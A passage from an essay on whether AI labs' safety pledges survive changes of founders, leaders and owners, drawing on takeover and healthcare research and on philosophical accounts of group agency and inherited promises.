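These cases show that labs can drop pledges without new people taking over, but we can't tell from them whether turnover makes it more likely. For that we would need to compare the share of pledges kept by labs with and without their founders. We can't estimate those shares from these cases, because most of them attracted attention when a pledge was weakened. Some pledges were also much harder to keep than others. Publishing a document on time is far easier than halting research for years, so a lab that kept more of its pledges may just have made easier ones.

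All three labs were also competing with one another and with OpenAI. Competition could have pushed founders and successors towards the same decision, which would hide any difference between them. But founders who stayed may have protected pledges that successors would have dropped. Those cases would be very hard to find, because the press rarely reports internal arguments that end with a lab keeping its pledge.

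Outsiders also can't observe why a founder's mind changed. Amodei may have come to believe that pausing alone would make the world less safe, or he may have come to care more about Anthropic's growth, and he could have approved the same announcement for either reason. The new policy offers one way to tell, because Anthropic has promised in it to delay if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot yet make a strong case that the risk is contained. If it goes ahead anyway, competition will no longer be a convincing explanation for the 2026 change.

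## Do new leaders and owners break inherited promises more often?

Companies, clinics and governments have changed leaders or owners far more often than AI labs have, so researchers can compare many cases. Most of their studies measure something looser than a public pledge, such as an unwritten promise to employees or the standard of care at a clinic, so they apply to labs only by analogy.

### Why a buyer might break promises that managers kept

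*Breach of Trust in Hostile Takeovers* (Shleifer and Summers, 1988) makes the best-known argument that new owners break old promises. In a hostile takeover, a buyer gains control of a company against its managers' wishes, usually by offering shareholders a premium over the market price.

The argument starts with unwritten promises. A company can't list in a contract everything it will want from an employee over thirty years. Instead, it lets the employee understand that good work now will bring higher pay and a secure job later, and the employee spends years learning skills that are useful only at that company. Both sides benefit from the deal.

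If a company underpaid its workers when they were young and overpays them now that they are old, its shareholders would gain by firing them. Young workers can foresee this, so they will accept such a deal only if they trust whoever will be in charge. Shleifer and Summers think shareholders therefore choose managers who will honour these promises even at a loss, often people who have spent 20 or 30 years at the company, and make them hard to remove.

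A hostile buyer gets around this by replacing the managers. The buyer has no loyalty to the workers, breaks the promises and shares the gain with the old shareholders through the premium it pays for their shares. The managers who made the promises never change their minds. The takeover must also surprise the workers, who would never have relied on the managers' good character if they had expected it.

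Breaking even a small promise can be worth a lot to a buyer. Shleifer and Summers imagine a company with sales of $100 a year that spends $70 on wages and $20 on materials, leaving $10 in profit. If investors want a 10% return, the company is worth $100. A 5% wage cut saves $3.50 a year, which adds $35 to that value. If the company instead spent half its profits forever on projects worth half their cost, it would lose about $25 of its value. So a buyer may gain more from cutting wages slightly than from ending a disastrous investment policy.

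Shleifer and Summers's main example is Carl Icahn's 1985 takeover of the airline TWA. Icahn paid a premium of $300 million to $400 million, and wage cuts then saved at least $200 million a year. They valued those savings at $800 million, or about $600 million after subtracting the shares and profit-sharing workers got in return. By this estimate, the workers lost at least one and a half times the premium.

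But TWA's old managers hadn't been protecting the workers. They had tried and failed to renegotiate wages, and Shleifer and Summers concede that they resisted Icahn to keep their own jobs. The people who made the promise would probably have broken it too, by cutting wages, if they had been able to.

Two economists who commented on Shleifer and Summers doubted the theory more generally. One of them, Bengt Holmstrom, asked why shareholders who can choose trustworthy managers couldn't also dismiss them once the promises became expensive, and keep the whole gain instead of sharing it with a buyer. Shleifer and Summers had argued that managers are hard to dismiss from inside the company because they largely control the board. Holmstrom thought it more likely that managers had given in to workers to make their own lives easier and couldn't credibly turn tough later, whereas a buyer like Icahn arrived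 with a reputation for toughness.

Oliver Williamson suggested that managers could afford generous wages only while regulation or weak competition protected their companies. Once that protection ended, wages would have to fall. On this view, the promise is broken because the company's circumstances changed, and the takeover is just how the company adjusted to them.

### What buyers did to pensions and senior jobs

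Pensions allow a better test than wages, because outsiders can see when a company takes money out of the fund. A traditional American pension plan pays benefits based on salary, so the company sets money aside on the assumption that its workers' pay will rise. If the company ends the plan early, it legally owes workers only the benefits they have earned at their current pay, and it can keep the surplus. Those who expected a pension based on their final salary lose out, although the company has not broken a contract.

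*Reversions of Excess Pension Assets after Takeovers* (Pontiff, Shleifer and Weisbach, 1990) examined 413 takeovers. Within two years, 15.1% of hostile buyers had taken back surplus pension money, compared with 8.4% of friendly buyers. The difference fits the theory that new leaders break inherited promises more often, since hostile buyers are more likely to replace the managers who made the promises.

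The effect was limited. About 85% of hostile buyers left the surplus alone. When the others took it, the money accounted for only about 11% of the premium on average, and Pontiff and colleagues concluded that it was too small to be the main source of takeover gains. Hostile buyers also choose their targets, and may have chosen companies whose old managers would soon have taken the money themselves.

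Gokhale, Groshen and Neumark (1992), in *Do Hostile Takeovers Reduce Extramarginal Wage Payments?*, looked for broken promises about pay. They used an annual salary survey of large employers in Cleveland, Cincinnati and Pittsburgh to compare the same employers before and after takeovers. After hostile takeovers, employers cut back their senior jobs, especially where pay rose steeply with seniority. Friendly mergers had no such effect. The gap in pay between junior and senior jobs hardly changed, so buyers seem to have saved money by removing the people the company owed most.

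However, only 6 of the 121 employers in this comparison had been through a hostile takeover, so one or two unusual companies could have produced the result. Generous pay for senior staff also didn't reliably predict which companies buyers would target. In the version published in 1995, Gokhale and colleagues found little evidence that a wish to take back such pay motivates takeovers, even if some of it disappears afterwards. A buyer may therefore break a promise even if that wasn't the reason for buying the company.

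Some buyers also have little reason to worry about their reputation with workers, because they plan to sell soon and won't be there when workers decide whether to trust the company again. Bhagat, Shleifer and Vishny (1990) found that two to three years after hostile takeovers, raiders, buyout teams and investment companies held only 20% of the assets. Most of the rest had passed to other companies in the same line of business.

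A larger and more recent study points the same way. *How do Private Equity Buyouts Affect Employee Pension Plans?* (Zhong, 2023) followed American pension plans from 1999 to 2021, including 1,622 whose sponsors were bought by private equity firms. These firms buy companies with a mix of investors' money and debt and aim to resell them at a profit. The new owners were about 5 percentage points more likely than other companies to freeze or end a plan in the first year, and about 12 points more likely within five years. A freeze lets workers keep benefits they have already earned but stops them from earning more.

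Zhong compared companies in the same industry and adjusted for company size and the age, size and costs of the plan. This can't rule out that private equity firms prefer companies already considering a freeze. An expanded version, Zhong (2024), adds that individual retirement accounts were unlikely to make up for what workers lost.

### What happened to patients after a sale

Health care has much better data on what changes after a sale, because the American government's Medicare programme records how each clinic treats its patients. Eliason, Heebsh and colleagues (2019), in *How Acquisitions Affect Firm Behavior and Performance*, studied dialysis clinics, which clean the blood of people whose kidneys have failed. They looked at more than 1,200 independent clinics that large chains bought over twelve years, and used records of nearly a million patients to compare each clinic before and after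 its sale.

| Measure | Change after a chain bought the clinic |
| --- | --- |
| Dose of Epogen, a profitable anaemia drug | +129% |
| Patients per employee | +11.7% |
| Chance that a patient goes into hospital in a given month | +4.2% |
| Chance that a new patient gets a transplant or joins the waiting list within a year | −8.5% |
| Chance that a new patient survives the first year | −1.7% |
| Chance that a session cleans the blood adequately | about +2% |
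| Medicare's payment per treatment | +6.9% |

A change in the patients doesn't easily explain these results, because new patients at the acquired clinics looked slightly healthier than before, which should have improved the outcomes. Weaker competition doesn't explain them either, because the effects were about as large where the sale left competition unchanged. Eliason and colleagues conclude that the chains brought their own methods. Chains don't buy clinics at random, though, so the figures apply to the kind of clinic that chains want to buy.

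The old owners could have given higher doses of Epogen too, but they had less reason to. The chains bought the drug at a discount, and an independent clinic that copied their doses would have made only 55% as much profit from it as they did. So a new owner may care about patients as much as the old one did but face different prices, which make the same standard of care more expensive to keep. Eliason and colleagues also found limited evidence that the effects were larger at clinics that had been non-profits.

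Studies of nursing homes come closer to isolating the effect of the kind of owner, because the homes in the main study were already run for profit. In that study, *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare*, Gupta, Howell and colleagues (2021) studied 1,674 homes that private equity firms bought in 128 deals between 2000 and 2017. They measured how many short-stay patients died during their stay or in the following 90 days.

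A simple before-and-after comparison with other homes showed deaths rising by 0.3 percentage points, or about 2% of the average rate. But the new owners had also begun to admit healthier patients, which would hide some of the harm. To correct for this, Gupta and colleagues compared patients by how close they lived to a home owned by private equity, since patients tend to choose a nearby home whatever their health. They estimated that going to a private equity home raised the death rate by 11%.

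They also found that nursing assistants, who do most of the daily care, worked 3% fewer hours per patient after a buyout. A buyout paid for with debt leaves a company less money for anything it isn't forced to do. Interest payments more than tripled, and the decline in quality was concentrated in homes with larger financial liabilities.

The gap between 2% and 11% is uncomfortably wide, and Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that they only partly account for how private equity firms choose their targets. Other research they cite is less negative. A study of five chains in Ohio found little sign of worse care, and another found that private equity increased nursing hours at homes that faced strong competition and reduced them at others. If competition can protect patients from a new owner, the effect of a sale depends on the constraints the owner faces.

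Neither study measured promises directly, and a clinic that sends fewer patients for transplants hasn't necessarily broken a promise. But safety work at a lab resembles good care in that customers can't easily see it, and it costs money that an owner could take as profit.

### Governments that inherit promises

Governments sign treaties and borrow money in their country's name, and their successors decide whether to honour these commitments. Governments resemble labs more than clinics do, because their promises are public and people can tell when a government breaks one.

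Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied military alliances. They distinguished new leaders who depended on the same groups in society as their predecessors from those who depended on different groups, such as workers instead of landowners. In countries that weren't democracies, a change in the groups a leader depended on made the government more likely to violate an alliance, but in democracies it made no clear difference.

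One likely reason is that a democratic leader has to work with legislatures, courts and voters who don't all change at once. Democracies may also be more careful about which alliances they join. The comparison's main weakness is that a new coalition in a dictatorship often comes to power through a coup or a revolution, which might end an alliance even if the new leader had nothing against it.

Sovereign debt can be used to test whether a new leader matters without such upheaval. Elected leaders in 36 countries defaulted on government debt 57 times between 1975 and 2005. If new leaders felt less bound by their predecessors' debts, they should default more often than re-elected leaders, and soon after taking office.

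| Quarter of the leader's term | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First-term leaders who defaulted | 13% | 8% | 6% | 9% |
| Re-elected leaders who defaulted | 10% | 10% | 11% | 10% |
| First-term leaders, new defaults only | 8% | 7% | 6% | 6% |
| Re-elected leaders, new defaults only | 10% | 8% | 8% | 10% |

The apparent burst of defaults by newcomers in the first row (13%) mostly disappears if we leave out countries that were already in default on some other debt. Without those countries, first-term leaders defaulted slightly less often than re-elected ones.

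In the model by Hatchondo and his co-authors, an impatient successor may default on a debt that a patient leader would have repaid. Defaults in good times would be even stronger evidence of this. If it were common, defaults while the economy was growing faster than usual should come soon after a change of leader. Of the 18 new defaults of this kind, 5 came in the first quarter of a term, 3 in the second and 5 in each of the last two.

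There were so few defaults that these figures could miss a moderate effect. They also combine new leaders who had the same supporters as their predecessors with new leaders who had very different supporters, so they don't contradict the findings on alliances. They do suggest that electing a new leader isn't enough to make a country much more likely to default.

### When the broken promise comes first

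Even a strong link between turnover and broken promises wouldn't show which caused the other. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who dislike what is happening to an organization can leave or stay and complain. Those who care most about its quality are often the first to leave, so the organization loses the people who would have complained most effectively.

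The psychologist Benjamin Schneider described a slower version of this in *The People Make the Place* (1987). People apply to organizations that suit them, organizations hire people who seem to fit, and those who turn out not to fit tend to leave, so the members become more alike over time.

Suppose a lab has 100 employees, 40 of whom care strongly about a safety pledge. The lab weakens the pledge, and half of these 40 resign within a year, along with 3 of the other 60. The lab replaces all 23 with people who applied because they liked its new direction. Supporters of the pledge are now 20% of the staff instead of 40%. The resignations followed the change, as several did at OpenAI, but a researcher who looked only at annual figures would see both in the same year and might conclude that the resignations caused the change. They can still contribute to later broken promises, because the next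 pledge will have half as many defenders.

Boards create a similar problem. If a company is losing money, its directors may hire a new chief executive to cut costs, including the cost of old promises. The new chief executive then cancels the promises, but any other newcomer would have done the same, because the board had already made the decision and would only have hired someone willing to carry it out.

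Gupta and colleagues found no sign that patients' outcomes were getting worse before the buyouts, which counts against the idea that these homes were already in decline. But this doesn't rule out that the old owners sold because a buyer planned to run the home differently. A cleaner test would compare organizations whose leaders suddenly died or fell ill, since nobody chose the timing of those changes.

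### A new person, a new coalition or a new owner

The evidence is strongest for changes of owner, mainly because of the research on dialysis clinics. That research covers more than a thousand sales, follows the same clinics over time and finds large changes in what they did. The evidence from nursing homes and pension plans also suggests that a change of owner matters, but it is less certain. In each case the new owner had a financial reason to behave differently, such as a drug discount, a heavy debt or a plan to resell.

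New owners may break inherited promises more often when they also replace the managers. Hostile buyers took pension money almost twice as often as friendly ones, though they may also have chosen different targets.

A change of coalition probably comes next. The alliance evidence suggests that who a leader depends on matters a great deal, at least where few institutions constrain the leader. A company may be more like a dictatorship than a democracy in this respect, since a chief executive with a friendly board can often change a policy without anyone else's agreement. A coalition can also change while the leader stays, as it did at OpenAI when Altman returned after the November 2023 board crisis.

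The case that a new leader alone makes broken promises more likely is the weakest. Elected newcomers didn't default noticeably more than long-serving leaders, and much of what a new chief executive does may reflect what the board wanted. The number of founders who have left is therefore less useful for predicting whether a lab will keep a pledge than whether control has passed to an owner who finds the pledge more burdensome. Google's purchase of DeepMind was a change of that kind, while SpaceX's purchase of xAI was not, because Musk controlled both companies.

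## Is an organization the same promisor after its members change?

Saying that a new owner broke a company's promise assumes that the company after the sale is the one that made the promise. Courts routinely assume this because they treat a company as one legal person however often its shareholders change. Philosophers disagree about whether it is the same company in any deeper sense. If it isn't, a lab whose founders have all left may not be the one that made the earlier promises, and so could not break them.

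### Promises as shorthand

One sceptical answer is that only the members of a group can make promises. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, quotes two defenders of this view. The nineteenth-century legal theorist John Austin thought we can describe a group as a subject "only by figment, and for the sake of brevity of discussion". A century later, Anthony Quinton wrote that talk of groups making decisions or promises is metaphorical. He thought that when we say the working class is determined to resist a law against trade unions, we just mean that all or most workers are.

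On this view, "the lab promised an outside review" means that most people at the lab in year 0 promised one. But most of them probably promised nothing, because a few executives wrote the pledge. Even if they had all signed it, the share of people at the lab who had made the promise would shrink each year as people left and others joined. Most of OpenAI's employees joined after the 2023 board crisis, so they would not have broken a promise if the company dropped a pledge from 2018.

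Philip Pettit, who developed the opposing view partly with Christian List, thinks some groups are agents in their own right. His argument starts from a problem with voting.

### Three directors who contradict themselves

Suppose a lab's three directors vote on a general principle, on whether it applies to a new model, and on what to do.

| | Safety comes before revenue when they conflict | This release is such a conflict | Delay this release |
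| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director is consistent. B would put safety first but thinks the model is safe enough to release. C sees a conflict between safety and revenue but would put revenue first. Yet the board as a whole holds that safety comes first, that this release conflicts with it, and that the release should go ahead anyway. This can happen because A and B form the majority that puts safety first, A and C form the majority that sees a conflict, and only A belongs to both.

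In one of Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. They agree that they should if the danger is serious, the protection works and they can bear the loss. Each worker doubts a different one of these conditions, so all three oppose the sacrifice, but each condition has two votes out of three. If they let their votes on the conditions settle the matter, the company will decide to do something that none of its members wanted, so its decision can't be just a summary of what the members decided.

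The votes can take place years apart. The lab might adopt the principle as a public pledge in year 0 and face the other two questions in year 5. Like the two founders with different discount factors, the board would then go back on its plan although nobody had left or changed their mind. But here the contradiction comes entirely from counting votes on connected questions, not from impatience.

The board could let all three votes stand and contradict itself. It could keep the principle and its application, and delay the release against the wishes of two of its three directors. Or it could release the model and give up one of the other judgments, either by repealing the pledge or by deciding that this release involves no conflict after all. Finding no conflict is especially tempting, because the pledge can then stay on the website. Karnofsky felt this sort of pressure at Anthropic to declare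 models below its thresholds.

### Why past commitments must sometimes beat present majorities

Pettit argues that any group with a purpose will eventually face this problem. The group has to make judgments to pursue its purpose, and at some point it will face a question to which only one answer fits its past judgments. If it ignores those judgments, its actions will work against each other, and neither its members nor outsiders will trust it to pursue its purpose.

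He gives the example of a political party that announces in March that it won't raise taxes and in June that it will spend more on defence. In September it votes on whether to spend more on other things too. A majority could support each of the three policies even if every member's own views were consistent. But a party that announced all three would become a laughing-stock. It could avoid this by withdrawing an earlier announcement, but if it did so every time its policies conflicted, nobody would take its announcements seriously.

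Suppose a lab pledges to hold a review in year 5. If most of the board wants the review when the time comes, the lab will hold it with or without the pledge. If most of the board doesn't want it and the current majority always wins, the pledge changes nothing. So a pledge matters only if it can sometimes override the current majority. A lab that always follows its current majority can predict what it will do but can't credibly promise to do it.

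Pettit allows a group to revoke a commitment occasionally. His argument shows that it can't do so routinely, but not that it must keep any particular pledge. A lab could keep forty minor commitments, drop the one that mattered most, and still be consistent enough to count as an agent.

Turnover is less of a threat to a group of this kind than it first seems. If the board delays the release, it keeps its pledge even though two of its three directors oppose the delay. If three strangers then replace the directors, the pledge is part of the record for them, just as it was for B and C. Since the group can keep a promise against the wishes of members who stayed, it can also do so against the wishes of members who arrived later.

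Pettit calls group agents persons of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety", and doesn't think they have feelings or a consciousness of their own. Their judgments depend entirely on what their members think and which procedures those members accept. He considers them persons because they state their commitments and we can hold them to those commitments. We can't do that with the general public. If a poll finds that voters want lower taxes and higher spending, there may be nobody to criticize, because each voter's views may be consistent.

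Moen, in *Redundant Group Agency*, objects that members don't always vote for what they believe. Suppose our board agrees to let its votes on the principle and its application settle whether to delay. Director C can then prevent the delay by voting that there is no conflict, despite believing that there is one. The board will officially find no conflict, by two votes to one, although two of its three directors believe there is one. Moen concludes that treating such groups as agents won't help us explain or predict what they do.

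This is a good objection if we want to predict whether a board will delay a model, and we would probably do better to study the directors. It is a weaker objection to the claim that the lab made a promise, since people also profess beliefs because it suits them, and we hold them to what they said.

### What happens when people join and leave

In Pettit's account, new members can be part of a group that holds past commitments without voting for those commitments. They can endorse the group's procedures just by staying when they could leave or object. But someone who doesn't object to how a lab makes decisions may still know nothing about a particular pledge.

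The philosopher Margaret Gilbert asks more of newcomers. She thinks that people who do something together have a joint commitment, which they make together and no one party can cancel alone. In *Joint Commitment*, Gilbert (2015) writes that people create one when each openly expresses readiness for it and all of them know this. If Bob asks Lily "Shall we dance?" and she says yes, that is enough to create a joint commitment, and each can demand that the other go through with it.

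All the parties to a joint commitment must agree to cancel it, unless they have some other understanding. In Gilbert's *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, Marta and José are walking to the bank when José announces that he is going home. Marta can fairly complain that he should have asked her first. By the same logic, if twenty founders jointly commit to a review, nineteen of them can't call it off without the twentieth.

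That would make most pledges almost impossible to change. But Gilbert also allows the parties to let one person or procedure decide for everyone, as when Jane tells her husband Tom to choose where they go. People who take a job at a company usually accept a similar arrangement, so its board can probably cancel a commitment on their behalf.

A founder who has resigned probably can't stop the others from cancelling, even without having agreed to cancel anything. Another of Gilbert's examples suggests why. Patty and Fred are walking up Fifth Avenue together for as long as it suits them both, so Patty can stop without asking. Employees generally work together on a similar understanding, since everyone knows that people resign. A founder who leaves on these terms probably gives up the duty to help with the review and, with it, the power to block a cancellation.

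Newcomers also become parties to the commitment by expressing readiness. A review of Gilbert's book *A Theory of Political Obligation* explains that they may do this through a series of actions over time. An engineer who knows about the pledge and spends a year building the tests it requires has plausibly joined the commitment. Private doubts don't prevent this, because Gilbert thinks people can share a goal while personally hoping it fails. But an engineer who has never heard of the pledge hasn't joined, and a lab that has grown as fast as Anthropic may have many people like that.

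Gilbert's account explains well why employees feel betrayed when their lab drops a pledge, because the parties to a joint commitment owe it to each other to keep it. It explains less about what the lab owes to anyone else. If everyone inside the lab agrees to cancel a promised review, no party to the commitment has a complaint, but outsiders who relied on the review may. Gilbert also treats agreements as joint commitments, so a lab that made an agreement with the public would need the public's consent to cancel it. But most pledges are announcements that nobody outside the lab formally accepted.

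Michael Bratman, Gilbert's main rival on this subject, explains joint action in terms of ordinary individual intentions. Roughly, two people share an intention to hold a review if each intends that they hold it together, each does so partly because the other does, and both know this. Smith (2015), in *Shared Agency on Gilbert and Deep Continuity*, thinks shared intentions and joint commitments make similar demands on people while they last. They differ mainly in how they end. One person can end a shared intention just by giving up their part of it, whereas a joint commitment lasts until the parties fulfil it or agree to drop it.

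A shared intention also can't pass to a replacement, as Roth (2023) notes in a review of Bratman's book *Shared and Institutional Agency*. If a new executive replaces one of three founders, the new trio may come to share a similar intention, but it will be a different one.

*Bratman on institutional agency* (Brown 2025) explains that, in Bratman's book, an institution has rules of procedure for settling questions and intends whatever those rules favour. Such an intention can survive a change of participants, and some participants may not know what it is. A lab whose board has voted for the review therefore still intends to hold it, presumably until the same procedure produces a different decision.

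Over longer periods, a new group of people replaces the one that accepted an institution's rules. The new group accepts similar rules, partly as a result of the earlier group's acceptance. Roth calls this a Lockean picture, after John Locke, who thought a person stays the same through continuity of consciousness. But Roth points out that the earlier generation's rules may have no authority over the current one. A new board might keep the founders' pledge only because it happens to favour a similar policy. The lab would still be the same institution, but its past promises would not in themselves give the board a reason to act.

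Brown objects instead to Bratman's view that an institution can do something without having any reason of its own. On Bratman's view, a medical supply company might send supplies abroad because some managers want to reduce suffering and others want to keep promises to donors, while the company itself takes no position. Brown replies that we need to know an institution's reasons to judge it. If two companies adopt the same green policy, the first for the environment and the second for profit, only the first deserves praise.

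We also need a company's reasons to judge its reversals. Anthropic may have weakened its promise to pause because it learned that pausing alone wouldn't help, or because a pause had come to seem too expensive. If a company can act for no particular reason, there may be no fact about which of these reasons explains the change, even if we knew everything the founders were thinking.

Carol Rovane takes a more radical position than Pettit. Rovane (2014) argues that rational unity makes an agent, and that this unity is always "a product of effort and will". Roughly, an agent exists wherever there is a sustained effort to think and act from one coherent set of commitments, whether in a whole human life, in part of one, or in a group. Pettit thinks that human beings come first and that each member decides whether to act in the group's name, a view Rovane considers an unstable compromise. Rovane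 (2019) describes most group agency as individual agency that happens to exist at the level of a group.

If Rovane is right, people belong to a lab, in the sense that matters here, for as long as they help make its decisions fit together. Successors who keep reconciling new decisions with an old pledge keep the promisor in existence, even if every founder has gone. Founders who stop trying to do this could end it while still in their jobs. They would then have a convenient excuse, that the lab that made the promise no longer exists.

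### Members, structure or purpose

If a group is just its members, it can't survive any change of membership, so an editorial board becomes a new board whenever an editor retires. Philosophers who find this implausible often say instead that a group's structure has to stay the same, meaning its positions and the relations between them.

Neither a rule based on membership nor one based on structure fits every group. Hanschmann (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Organized Social Groups*, notes that the Chicago White Sox had entirely different members in 1906 and 2005 but were the same baseball team. But Simon & Garfunkel arguably couldn't have survived the replacement of Simon. Hanschmann also imagines a climbing club that starts with three members, each with one job. One dies, many others join, and the original jobs become pointless, so the club creates new ones such as treasurer. Most people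 would say it was the same club throughout, though both its membership and structure had changed.

Lasagni (2022), in *Social Groups and the Problem of Persistence through Change*, defends the structural view by making it more flexible. In some structures, only a particular person can fill a certain position. The band Florence and the Machine carried on after its drummer left in 2018, but it probably couldn't replace Florence. A structure can also change within limits set by the group's basis, such as a charter, a law or an agreement between members. A committee whose charter allows both majority and unanimous voting can switch between them and remain the same committee, but if the charter forbids unanimous voting, switching to unanimous voting makes it a different committee.

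Companies' rules normally provide for new directors and shareholders, so by this test a lab can replace all of them and remain the same group. Anthropic's structure reserves a special vote for certain founders, but it also specifies what changes when fewer than three of them remain, so the company would survive their departure.

OpenAI's 2025 reorganization is a harder case. The board approved it after the company negotiated with two state attorneys general, which suggests that it stayed within legal limits. However, Lasagni acknowledges that a group's identity may also depend on unwritten beliefs and habits, which are difficult to identify. If OpenAI's identity depended partly on a shared understanding that investors' profits would always be capped, removing the cap might have made it a different organization.

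Applied to promises, Lasagni's test has the strange result that more serious violations are easier to excuse. A lab that restructured itself in a way its charter forbade would become a different group, so we couldn't blame it for breaking the old group's word. Continuity of purpose has the same defect. If a lab stays the same only while it pursues its original mission, then abandoning the mission creates a new lab that never had that mission. Purpose can help donors and employees decide whether a lab still deserves their support, but it is a poor guide to what the lab owes.

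### When a group splits

In 2021 a group of former OpenAI employees, led by Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic. Some of them, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, had been at OpenAI when it published its Charter in 2018. If organizations remain bound by their promises over time, we need to know whether the Charter's promises stayed with OpenAI or went with the people who left.

Splits are a problem for most theories of identity. If one group splits into two, they can't both be identical to the original, because then they would be identical to each other. One could avoid this by saying that there were two groups with the same members all along, but nobody at OpenAI in 2018 would have said that they worked for two organizations.

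Some philosophers avoid the problem by treating a group that exists today as one brief stage in a series. On this view, the group promised something in 2018 if a suitably related earlier stage did, and which relations are suitable can depend on why we are asking. So there was only one group before the split, and each of the two later groups may count as having been that group for some purposes.

Anthropic's founders can trace their work on safety back to their years at OpenAI, but it doesn't follow that Anthropic inherited OpenAI's pledges. OpenAI's Charter promises to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that is close to AGI and to assist it instead. If Anthropic had inherited that promise, whichever of the two companies fell behind might have to help the other. Anthropic's founders never made that promise on Anthropic's behalf.

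OpenAI also kept its name, its board, its Charter and most of its staff, so this was closer to a group resignation than to an even split. In Bratman's terms, the people who left could take their shared intentions with them, but the decisions made through OpenAI's procedures stayed with OpenAI. OpenAI is therefore still bound by its early commitments, and Anthropic is bound by those it has made since its founding, such as its 2023 promise to pause. Anthropic inherited its founders' 2018 aims but not OpenAI's pledges, even if it is now more faithful to those aims than OpenAI is.

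An even split would be more difficult. Suppose a lab promises a fifth of its computing power to safety research, then splits into two halves, neither of which keeps the old board. It makes sense to treat both halves as the promisor, because if each spends a fifth of its own computing power, together they spend what the lab promised. If the lab had promised to publish a report, it would be enough for either half to publish it. But if it had promised never to build weapons, both halves would have to refrain. Otherwise a lab could escape the promise by moving its weapons work into one half.

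A merger can leave an organization with two promises that it can't both keep. If a lab that has ruled out military work merges with a company that has promised software to an army, the merged company is a later stage of both, so it has both promises to keep. Something similar eventually happened after Google bought DeepMind. DeepMind's founders had reportedly won a condition against military use of its technology, but Google agreed to let the Pentagon use models that DeepMind builds.

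### A lab with nobody left from the beginning

Suppose that over ten years a lab replaces all its founders, directors, staff and owners, a few at a time and always according to its own rules, and that nobody formally withdraws the pledge.

| What makes the promisor | Does the lab still carry the pledge? | What would end this |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The people who promised | No | It ended as they left |
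| Procedures that hold the group to its record | Yes | Routinely ignoring the record |
| A joint commitment | Yes, if newcomers kept joining it | Cancellation by the parties, or by a board acting for them |
| A shared intention | No | It ended when the first founder left |
| An institution's rules of procedure | Yes | A new decision under those rules |
| An effort to act coherently | Yes, if current leaders still make it | Giving up the effort |
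| A structure | Yes | A change that the group's charter forbids |
| A series of related stages | Yes, for most purposes | Too weak a link to the earlier stages |

The two accounts that imply an organization is not the same promisor after its members change work least well for organizations in general. The sceptical view can't explain how a lab with thousands of employees makes a promise in the first place, and Bratman applies his account of shared intentions mainly to small groups. So gradual turnover alone probably doesn't release a lab from its pledges.

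The other accounts disagree more about cancellation. On Bratman's view of institutions, and on Gilbert's if employees have given the board authority, a new board can end the commitment with a properly conducted vote. But the vote settles only what the lab now intends and what its members owe one another. The lab still made a promise to people outside it, who had no say in the vote.

A sudden takeover is harder for some of these accounts to handle than ten years of gradual change. If a buyer dismisses everyone in one day and throws out the old procedures, the agent that Pettit or Rovane describes may no longer exist. Yet it would be odd to release the buyer from the organization's pledge on those grounds, since the buyer probably paid partly for a reputation that the pledge had helped to build.

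A company under new control usually keeps enforcing its old patents, collecting its old debts and advertising its founding year. It can't reasonably do all this and also say that a different organization made its promises. OpenAI's claim that it began as a non-profit and still is one makes sense only if it is the same organization that made the early pledges. Critics who say that OpenAI broke its word may be wrong about what it did, but they have identified the right promisor. They would need a further argument to blame a director who joined last year.

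## Are successors morally bound by promises they never made?

Even if a lab with new leaders is still the party that made a promise, it depends on people to keep that promise, and a director who joined last year had no part in making it. Thomas Jefferson and James Madison debated a similar problem in letters about national debt.

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789, Jefferson argued that one generation has no right to bind another. He thought it self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use the land and enjoy what it produces, but only during its own lifetime. If a generation could borrow without limit against the land, he argued, it could consume the produce of many generations to come, and the land would belong to the dead. He imagined Louis XV borrowing from lenders in Genoa so that he and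 his contemporaries could eat, drink and be merry. They would pay nothing for 19 years, and France would then pay 12.5% interest a year for ever. In Jefferson's view, the next generation would owe the lenders nothing.

Jefferson got the figure of 19 years from mortality tables, which showed that half the adults alive on a given day would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He thought a nation's debts and laws should expire once most of the adults who made them had died. Suppose we apply his rule to a lab and count departures as deaths. If a fifth of the remaining original members left each year, half would be gone in just over three years, and OpenAI's four-year promise of computing power would have expired before the four years were up.

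Jefferson considered the objection that successors are free anyway because they can repeal whatever they dislike. He answered that factions, bribery and unfair representation make repeal much harder than letting a law expire. His answer matters more for a pledge that founders have protected by giving someone else a veto than for an ordinary pledge, which a board can drop quickly.

Thomas Paine's *Rights of Man* (1791) replied to Edmund Burke, who had cited a declaration in which the English Parliament submitted itself and its posterity to William and Mary for ever. Paine called governing from beyond the grave "the most ridiculous and insolent of all tyrannies". He accepted that Parliament could act for itself and the people it represented, but denied that it could act for people who didn't exist yet.

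In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, Madison replied in February 1790 that the living have a natural claim only to the earth in its natural state. What the dead have added to it, he wrote, forms "a charge against the living who take the benefit". If a country borrows to fight off an invasion that would have harmed its people for generations, he thought later generations could fairly pay part of the cost, provided they never owed more than they had received. The Genoese loan would certainly fail this test, and Madison admitted that few national debts would pass it.

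A lab's pledge is more like the war debt if it brought in researchers and donations that the lab still depends on, and more like the debt for the king's banquet if it only improved the founders' reputations for a year.

Madison also warned that if laws expired on a fixed date, property would lose value as the date approached. Similarly, if a lab's pledge lapsed once most of its makers had left, someone deciding whether to join in the lab's third year would have little reason to rely on it.

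### Binding yourself and binding other people

One could try to justify a founder's restrictions on a successor as a form of self-control. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast and ignore his orders, so that he could hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), Jon Elster notes that many writers have explained constitutions this way, and that Spinoza compared Ulysses with the kings of Persia, who couldn't repeal established laws.

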